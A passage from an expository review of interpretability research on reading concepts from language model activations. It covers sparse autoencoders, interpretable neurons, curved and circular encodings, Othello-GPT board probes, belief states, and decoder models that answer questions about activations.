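| Features on | State | Score | Answer for feature 1 |
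|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | off |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | on |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | off |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | off |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | on |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | on |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | off |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | off (wrong) |

The scheme fails only when all three features are on. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, this happens with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If each is on half the time, the probability is 1 in 8. The scheme works because the features are sparse, meaning each is usually off.

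No identifier could do better, because the encoder maps two inputs with different values to the same state. The state is (0, 0) both when every feature is on and when every feature is off. If each feature is on 5% of the time, every feature being off is 6,859 times as likely as every feature being on, so "off" is the better guess.

The raw score differs from x₁ whenever feature 2 or feature 3 is on, which is nearly 10% of the time. Applying a threshold removes almost all of this interference, but the result shows only whether feature 1 is on, not how strongly.

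We can also treat the two coordinates as neurons. Feature 1 happens to have its own neuron, since z·v₁ is the first coordinate, but feature 2 shares the second neuron with feature 3. That neuron holds 0.87(x₂ − x₃), so feature 2 pushes it up and feature 3 pushes it down. An identifier for feature 2 that checks only this neuron fails whenever features 2 and 3 are both on, which is 1 case in 400. The weighted sum z·v₂ uses both neurons and fails in 1 case in 8,000. So a neuron can be a much worse identifier than a weighted sum, even if only one feature pushes it up.

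With more dimensions there is room for many more features. In general, the score for feature i is

z·vᵢ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all other features j.

If the directions are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the typical size of vᵢ·vⱼ is 1/√d. With k other features on, the interference has a typical size of √(k/d). For d = 4,096 and k = 40, that is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 almost never fails. For k = 1,000, it is about 0.5, and the same threshold gives a false alarm in roughly one case in six. The typical interference depends on how many other features are on at the same time, not on how many are stored.

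### Sparse autoencoders

A labelled dataset can find one feature's direction at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find all of them at once, without labels. An SAE is a small network trained on a model's activations. For each entry i in a large dictionary, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, rᵢ·(z − b) + βᵢ),

then rebuilds the activation as b + Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training penalises the difference between z and the rebuilt version, and also penalises using many features at once. (Some designs set a fixed limit on the number of active features instead.)

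In the terms used for probes, rᵢ is a reading direction, −βᵢ is a threshold and dᵢ is a writing direction. An SAE therefore provides ready-made identifiers, often tens of thousands or more. The features have no names, so a person or a language model still has to work out what each one represents from the texts on which it is active. In a small language model, Anthropic found features for uppercase text, DNA sequences, surnames in citations and function arguments in Python code.

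These identifiers can be wrong even when reconstruction is good. In the example with three features, the state with all three on is (0, 0). An SAE can reconstruct this state perfectly with no active features, and so give the wrong answer for all three.

SAEs also have two well-known faults. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, a feature for animals might split into separate features for pets, farm animals and fish, leaving no single feature that identifies animals in general.

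The other is absorption, in which a feature fails to fire where a more specific one does. The penalty on active features can cause this directly. Suppose a model stores "animal" along a vector a and "dog" along a perpendicular vector d, both of length 1. Text about a dog has the activation a + d. An SAE could rebuild it from two features, each with strength 1, or from a single feature that points along a + d, with strength √2 (about 1.41). The single feature gives a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths. The SAE can then read "animal" along a − d, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. Anyone who uses this feature to identify animals will miss every dog, and may not notice, because the feature still looks right wherever it fires. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, cite both faults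 as causes of polysemanticity in learned features, which SAEs were supposed to solve.

### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features match a model's own concepts, a probe trained on those features should need less data than one trained on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they took the SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression. Most of the results are for Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs of up to a million features.

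They simulated a researcher who picks whichever method does best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on new test data. They chose this over comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary one because someone who tries enough SAEs will eventually find one that wins by luck. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

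SAE features might still help when data is poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried training sets with as few as two examples, and sets in which as few as 5% of the examples had the concept. The imaginary researcher picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but this still brought no average gain. In a direct comparison with up to half the training labels flipped, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.

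On eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the test examples by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. But recognising politicians among historical figures seemed to need all eight features. Across the 113 datasets, probes that used more features did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE gives each concept its own feature.

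Anthropic's researchers had reached a milder version of this conclusion in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. They found that SAE features had advantages in a few scenarios when used in classifiers that detect text about bioweapons, but that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where accuracy matters most.

Other comparisons test whether features are good for writing. In *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark where the model has to bring a given concept into its answers, simple baselines beat SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. When they chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, their SAEs came close to LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. So the dictionary did contain useful writing directions, but they were hard to find. However, much of the appeal of SAEs was that they avoided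 the need for supervision.

I think these experiments show that SAEs are a poor choice for someone who already has a concept and labels for it. They provide less evidence about the other use of SAEs, which is finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

### The case for readable neurons

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and the SAE only approximately reconstructs the model's activations. Using the model's own neurons avoids both problems, so it matters whether they are as uninterpretable as the field believed.

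Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated each neuron's effect on this preference, left the neurons with the largest effects unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activations. About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the preference. Fixing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features had to be a similar size.

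Neurons looked worse than SAEs in earlier work partly because that work used the coordinates of the MLP's output, the sum h₁w₁ + … + hₙwₙ, instead of the activations hₖ. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that the output coordinates lack. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

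Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large effects, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

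Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For instance, one neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, but more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines.

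On this account, most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains polysemanticity in InceptionV1. When the network's architecture was given ordinary improvements, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly learned copies of existing neurons.

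Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, give more systematic measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 2.9%.
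- They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the neurons that caused them and the neurons that used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to any given description. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

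In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

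### More neurons in larger models, and the choice of texts

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose with size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

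| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

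These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve one choice between two verb forms, with every other neuron held at its average. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions about ordinary text, with every other neuron set to zero. The numbers imply that a complete account of even one prediction in a large model would involve a very large number of neurons, but not that any given neuron is hard to understand.

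Some of the apparent clarity may also come from the router. Neurons in an expert seem selective partly because they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

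testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts researchers use. A method that explains a model's behaviour on familiar text might fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation of the neurons predicts behaviour better than just reading the prompt. The post offers no experiment to support the objection.

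### One job per neuron and one neuron per concept

A single neuron is a good identifier for a concept only if it meets two conditions. The concept must nearly always be present when the neuron fires, which prevents false alarms, and the neuron must nearly always fire when the concept is present, which prevents misses. Even if neurons turn out to be readable, that establishes only the first condition, so a concept may still lack a neuron that reliably fires for it.

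For example, suppose a network has ten neurons for ten equally common breeds of dog, and each fires only for its own breed. Used to identify dogs, each neuron gives no false alarms but misses 90% of dogs, while the sum of all ten is always correct. Conversely, if the neuron for cat faces and car fronts fires for every cat, one neuron covers the concept "cat" but also gives false alarms for cars.

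Most of the 2026 evidence that neurons are readable is about what they do. It is much weaker evidence that concepts have their own neurons, and some of it suggests they don't. Cammarata reports that a general car neuron splits into neurons for many specific cars when the network has more capacity, so a broad concept may be spread over more neurons in a larger model. In the circuit for the Texas question, the "Dallas" group consists of one neuron mainly about Houston and another about various places in Texas. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

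Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested more directly whether a concept has its own neuron, by fitting probes that can use only k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with many neurons, the concept has a neuron of its own. They found individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular features. But when a concept is spread over many neurons, individual neurons can be a poor basis for explanations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) were both more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons.

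### Neurons as detectors

A readable neuron can serve as an identifier without training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using such neurons to identify harmful text. They selected the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the words that its output vector makes more likely. Neither method needed labelled examples of harmful text.

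The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some gap is expected because a single neuron is a linear reader with all its weight on one coordinate, so a probe fitted to the same neurons can match it and, with enough labels, improve on it. Neurons are more attractive when labels are scarce, or when someone wants to check for a concept before collecting examples.

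The same neurons did relatively better at steering models. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that fails to answer a dangerous question may still hold the answer in its weights.

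## Concepts encoded as curves, circles and combinations

Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and linear probes each give a single score that rises along one direction. This works for a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies in amount. It works less well for the days of the week, because Monday follows Sunday and no arrangement of the days along a line puts every day next to both of its neighbours.

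### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days around a circle in calendar order. If k runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the ideal coordinates are

z = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

An identifier can measure the angle θ of this point from Monday, compute 7θ/2π and round to the nearest day. To find the circle's plane within the much larger latent space, Engels and colleagues kept the five directions along which the activations varied most and fitted a linear map from these to the two coordinates above. An ordinary linear probe therefore reads each coordinate, and only the last step, computing the angle, is nonlinear.

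| Day (k) | Coordinates | Dot product with Wednesday | Best linear estimate of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (0) | (1, 0) | −0.22 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday (1) | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday (2) | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | 1.20 |
| Thursday (3) | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.62 | 3.00 |
| Friday (4) | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.22 | 4.80 |
| Saturday (5) | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 | 5.25 |
| Sunday (6) | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.90 | 4.00 |

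"Is it Wednesday?" has a linear identifier. The dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. The day number k has no linear identifier, because any linear score rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other, so it can't increase steadily from Monday to Sunday. The best linear estimate explains 66% of the variance in k and gives Monday a higher number than Tuesday.

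The angle also identifies the day correctly when a state lies closer to the centre than usual. If a Wednesday state lies at three-quarters of the usual distance, its score falls to 0.75, which is below the threshold, but its angle stays the same.

Two coordinates may encode two separate concepts rather than one two-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, as with separate directions for breeds of dog. A circle can't be split into independent parts because its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing one determines the other up to its sign.

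Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's point on the circle and setting the rest of it to its average had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it got only 8 questions right, about what guessing would give.

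### Between the days

On a circle of weekdays, the points between Monday and Tuesday might represent times in between. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that these shifts represent time. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size along a separate direction for early and late changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost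 entirely outside the weekday plane.

Moving the state around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 changed the model's output slowly near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Days of the week are discrete, however, so this result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as age or temperature.

An identifier that measures angles from a fixed centre can also misread a day because of the words before it. In excerpts from web pages, the preceding words shifted all seven days by roughly the same amount, without rotating the circle. States for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Gupta and colleagues ran each excerpt with all seven weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven states, which cut the scatter to 0.23.

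### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters since the last line break along a curve. This count doesn't repeat like the days of the week, so a model could also store it along a straight line. The model was given text with a fixed line width, in which it has to predict where each line ends. To do this, it must track the count, compare it with the line width and judge whether the next word fits.

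The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which would mean a typical error of about five characters if all 150 counts were equally common. An accurate linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model stores a concept along a line.

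The curve is a compromise between saving dimensions and keeping the values apart. Suppose that no state may be further than 1 from the origin. An invented example with 150 counts shows the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Twisted curve | 4 | 0.151 |
| A separate direction for every count | 150 | 1.414 |

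The twisted curve places count n at (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, where θ = 2πn/150. Neighbouring counts on this curve are 11 times as far apart as on the line, so the same noise causes fewer mistakes. Lengthening the line would also spread the counts out, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that very large activations cause problems in transformers, and that the rescaling step between layers removes much of the benefit.

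Because the curve twists, distant counts can look similar. In the invented example, the dot product between two counts is −0.10 if they are 15 apart and 0.65 if they are 30 apart. A linear reader for "is the count 40?" therefore responds more strongly at 70 than at 55. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of ripple in Claude, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports one for the months of the year, whose points rise and fall in a third dimension around their circle.

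Extra dimensions also help the model calculate. An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products between vectors computed from them. Some heads in Claude rotate the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger. The dot product then peaks when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would have no such peak.

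Near the end of the model, the encoding is much flatter. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces with little curvature, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. So whether a concept needs a nonlinear reader can depend on the layer.

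### Ages, colours and the night sky

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curves for ages, temperatures and years in Llama-3.1-8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along the other dimension.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether seven open models represent the positions of objects in the night sky. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then fitted a linear map from the eight main directions of variation to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position from the others. In six of the models, the best layers gave an R² of 65–85% and a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation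 has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so these models do represent the layout of the sky, but only roughly.

The choice of target matters here too. A star's position can be described by its coordinates on a flat chart of the sky or by the three coordinates of a point on a sphere. The chart's east–west coordinate jumps at the edge, even though the stars on either side are neighbours, while the sphere's coordinates change continuously. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested both descriptions and found that the chart's east–west coordinate added nothing to the explanation of distances between activations.

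It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. The sphere almost disappeared from the eight main directions when prompts about the same objects were more general. gpt-oss-120b, the only model that showed little trace of the sphere, still placed over 70% of the objects within one degree when asked directly for coordinates.

### Moving along the curve

Curvature also affects how to write a concept into the latent space. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the state is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where no day scores much higher than the rest. The path around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

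*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations for each value and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The model's answers moved through neighbouring values in order along the curve. Along the straight line, they jumped between distant values and sometimes shifted to unrelated words. They also measured how far the answers strayed from those the model gives without intervention. The total deviation was, on average, 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve. In a small video model of a car on a hill, the straight path produced blurred cars, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the slope.

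Both paths start and end at the same states, so the curve helps only someone who wants an intermediate value. The experiments on language models changed activations at layer 28 of 32, where a change passes almost directly into the output probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues used the same weekday prompts but intervened at layer 2, the answers changed in steps. Smooth steering near the output is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers represent intermediate values.

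### Reading a curve in pieces

Sparse autoencoders tend to break a curve into pieces because training rewards them for using few active features at a time. For the weekday circle, an autoencoder could learn four features, one for each end of the two axes, but every day except Monday would then need two active features. If it instead learned seven features, one for each day, it would need only one active feature at a time.

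Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in the character count. Ten features covered the range from 1 to 150 characters, with about two active at a time. One fired between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Together the ten features reconstructed the curve well, but someone who inspected only one would find a detector for medium-length lines and might never learn that the model counts characters.

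Bhalla and colleagues distinguish this tiling from capture, in which a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture, which they call dilution, in which many features overlap and only some are specific to one part of the curve. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year.

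Recovering the whole concept requires regrouping the features. Engels and colleagues grouped features that point in similar directions. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, their tests for irreducible features ranked weekdays 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Bhalla and colleagues object that features on distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. They instead grouped features by whether they fire together or exclude one another. This recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, they compared their grouping measures on only three concepts and describe regrouping as a workaround until better methods exist.

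Anyone who already has labels can fit a curve directly. If s(u) is the point on the curve for value u, the identifier finds the closest point:

c(z) = the u that minimises ‖z − s(u)‖,

after projecting the activation onto the subspace that contains the curve. Another option is a family of linear probes, one for each value or range of values, with the highest score giving the answer. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 such probes for the character count, and their typical error was five characters.

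*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels. It divides the latent space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. To read an activation, the method finds the region that fits it best and measures its position within that region. The method did better than sparse autoencoders at isolating the part of an activation that a model uses for a given fact. For the continent a place belongs to, it scored 85.7% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 71.7% for sparse autoencoders and 84.2% for a leading supervised method. On a multiple-choice task it scored 80.2%, well below the supervised method's 92.0%.

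Regions can also split a concept. For example, happiness and surprise fell into separate regions within a larger neighbourhood for emotions. Of the 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. To read out "emotion", someone would again have to decide which regions belong together.

### Mine or theirs

A concept may appear to need a nonlinear reader only because the researcher chose the wrong values for it. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) fitted probes for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while the best nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board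 nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same model and changed the labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent:

| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
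| Linear: mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic is simple. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × p,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. This is the exclusive-or again. If the activation stores m and p along separate directions and the two are independent, black and white discs have the same average activation, so a linear reader can't tell them apart. It can still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty, so a reader that finds all of them and guesses the other colours at random should score about 76%, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

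The linear identifier is easy to turn into one for colour. Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns (apart from the occasional pass), so one can read m and reverse the answer on white's turns. Nanda and colleagues also changed the board inside the model by adding the "mine" or "theirs" vector for a square. The model's predictions of legal moves on the altered board then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method and 2.7 with no intervention. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which also fits the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similarly accurate linear probes at the same depth in much smaller versions of the model, including one with a single layer.

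Choosing the right values for a concept can turn a nonlinear encoding into a linear one, as it did for weekdays and the night sky. But this can become circular, because any encoding is linear if the researcher defines the target as whatever a linear probe returns. "Mine or theirs" avoids this problem because anyone who knows the rules can label the squares without looking at the model. The edits also worked, which is further evidence that the model uses these values.

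### Concepts whose value is a probability

When the input doesn't determine the value of a concept, the best a model can do is track probabilities. Suppose a source has two modes. It produces a 1 with probability 0.8 in mode A and 0.2 in mode B. Before each new symbol, it has a 10% chance of switching modes. If both modes are equally likely at first, the probability of mode A is 0.80 after one 1. The possible switch lowers it to 0.74, and a second 1 raises it to 0.92.

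If the concept is the source's mode, t(o) is A or B, and even the best possible identifier will sometimes be wrong. If the concept is instead the correct probability given the input, t(o) is 0.92, and an identifier can be correct every time, even when the source is in mode B. Such a probability distribution over hidden states is called a belief state.

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves every point in the triangle to a new position. For some sources, each symbol squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller part of itself, so longer sequences produce smaller copies within copies. According to Engels and colleagues, Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted and found a fractal of this kind in a transformer trained on such a source.

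If activations encode probabilities linearly, a linear probe for log-odds will be somewhat inaccurate, and vice versa. Liu and colleagues' theorem about next-token training predicts that log-probabilities are encoded linearly, so testing only one of the two scales would be a mistake.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a belief with continuous values. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The activations traced one curve as the mean varied and another as the spread varied.

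Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy in the earliest layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, so a single direction didn't work for the whole range. The last layer's result is unsurprising, because the activation there determines the model's predictions. The earlier layers are better evidence that the model computes the mean before it needs to output a prediction.

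When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions around 500 had much too large a spread. Moving them along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

Uncertainty about weekdays takes a different form. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The model's states stayed near the angle of one day or the other but moved 21–27% closer to the centre. If the model stored an even split between two days as the average of their vectors, the state would lie at an angle halfway between them. An identifier that reads only the angle would name one of the days and miss the uncertainty.

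### Concepts spread over tokens and layers

Each of these readers takes a single vector from one token at one layer, but a concept can move between tokens across layers. On the weekday questions, Mistral 7B copies the starting day from its own token to the last token at layers 15 to 17, so a reader applied to the last token before then would miss it. After layer 17, the day may still be readable from its original token, but changing it there has little effect on the answer.

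In the line-breaking task, Claude represents the current character count at the latest token and the line width at earlier line breaks. The number of characters remaining depends on both, so a simple readout from either token can't recover it until an attention head combines them. Since transformers are almost surely injective, the last token's vector probably still contains the information, but the readout might have to compute the count.

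A concept can also be divided among the attention heads in a layer. In Claude's first layer, the output of each important head lies almost along a single line, and only the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Five heads in that layer together predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads across the first two layers raised it to 0.97. The heads that detect the end of a line of text also represent information jointly. One of them gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but the outputs of other heads distinguish the two cases, so studying that head alone would wrongly suggest that the model confuses them.

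The timing can also vary from input to input. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the model's legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. The researchers suggest that the model has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. A probe on a late layer can therefore read the whole board correctly even when the model computed its move at an earlier layer, without needing the complete board.

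Li and colleagues argue that editing the model's representation of the board at one layer is unlikely to work, because later layers also use activations from earlier tokens, which still reflect the old board. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

The simplest way to read several tokens is to average a linear probe's scores over them. This works for a concept that leaves traces at many tokens, such as the topic of a text, but fails for one that depends on how two tokens relate, such as whether two witnesses give the same answer. The average is a linear function of the tokens' vectors, so if each witness's "yes" or "no" appears only at that witness's token, it can't separate agreement from disagreement. A nonlinear reader that receives both vectors can, though the comparison may then happen in the reader rather than in the model.

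## Asking a second model what an activation means

A probe for sentiment can't tell anyone what language a text is in, so each new concept needs its own labels and its own fit. A language model that accepts activations as well as words avoids this, because the user can name the concept in a question. Write D for such a decoder and q for the question. Fixing the question gives an ordinary identifier,

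c_q(z) = D(z, q),

so one trained decoder stands for as many identifiers as there are questions. The model that produced the activation is called the subject model.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

Researchers insert an activation z by putting a placeholder token in the decoder's prompt and either replacing that token's vector with z or adding z to it. The question follows as ordinary text. The decoder is usually a copy of the subject model, so z has the right number of coordinates. An early method, Patchscopes, uses the copy without further training, but most later methods fine-tune it.

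LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, gets its labels from instructions. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" along with activations from the conversation, and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction. In some examples the activations come only from later messages, so the decoder has to detect the instruction's effect on them.

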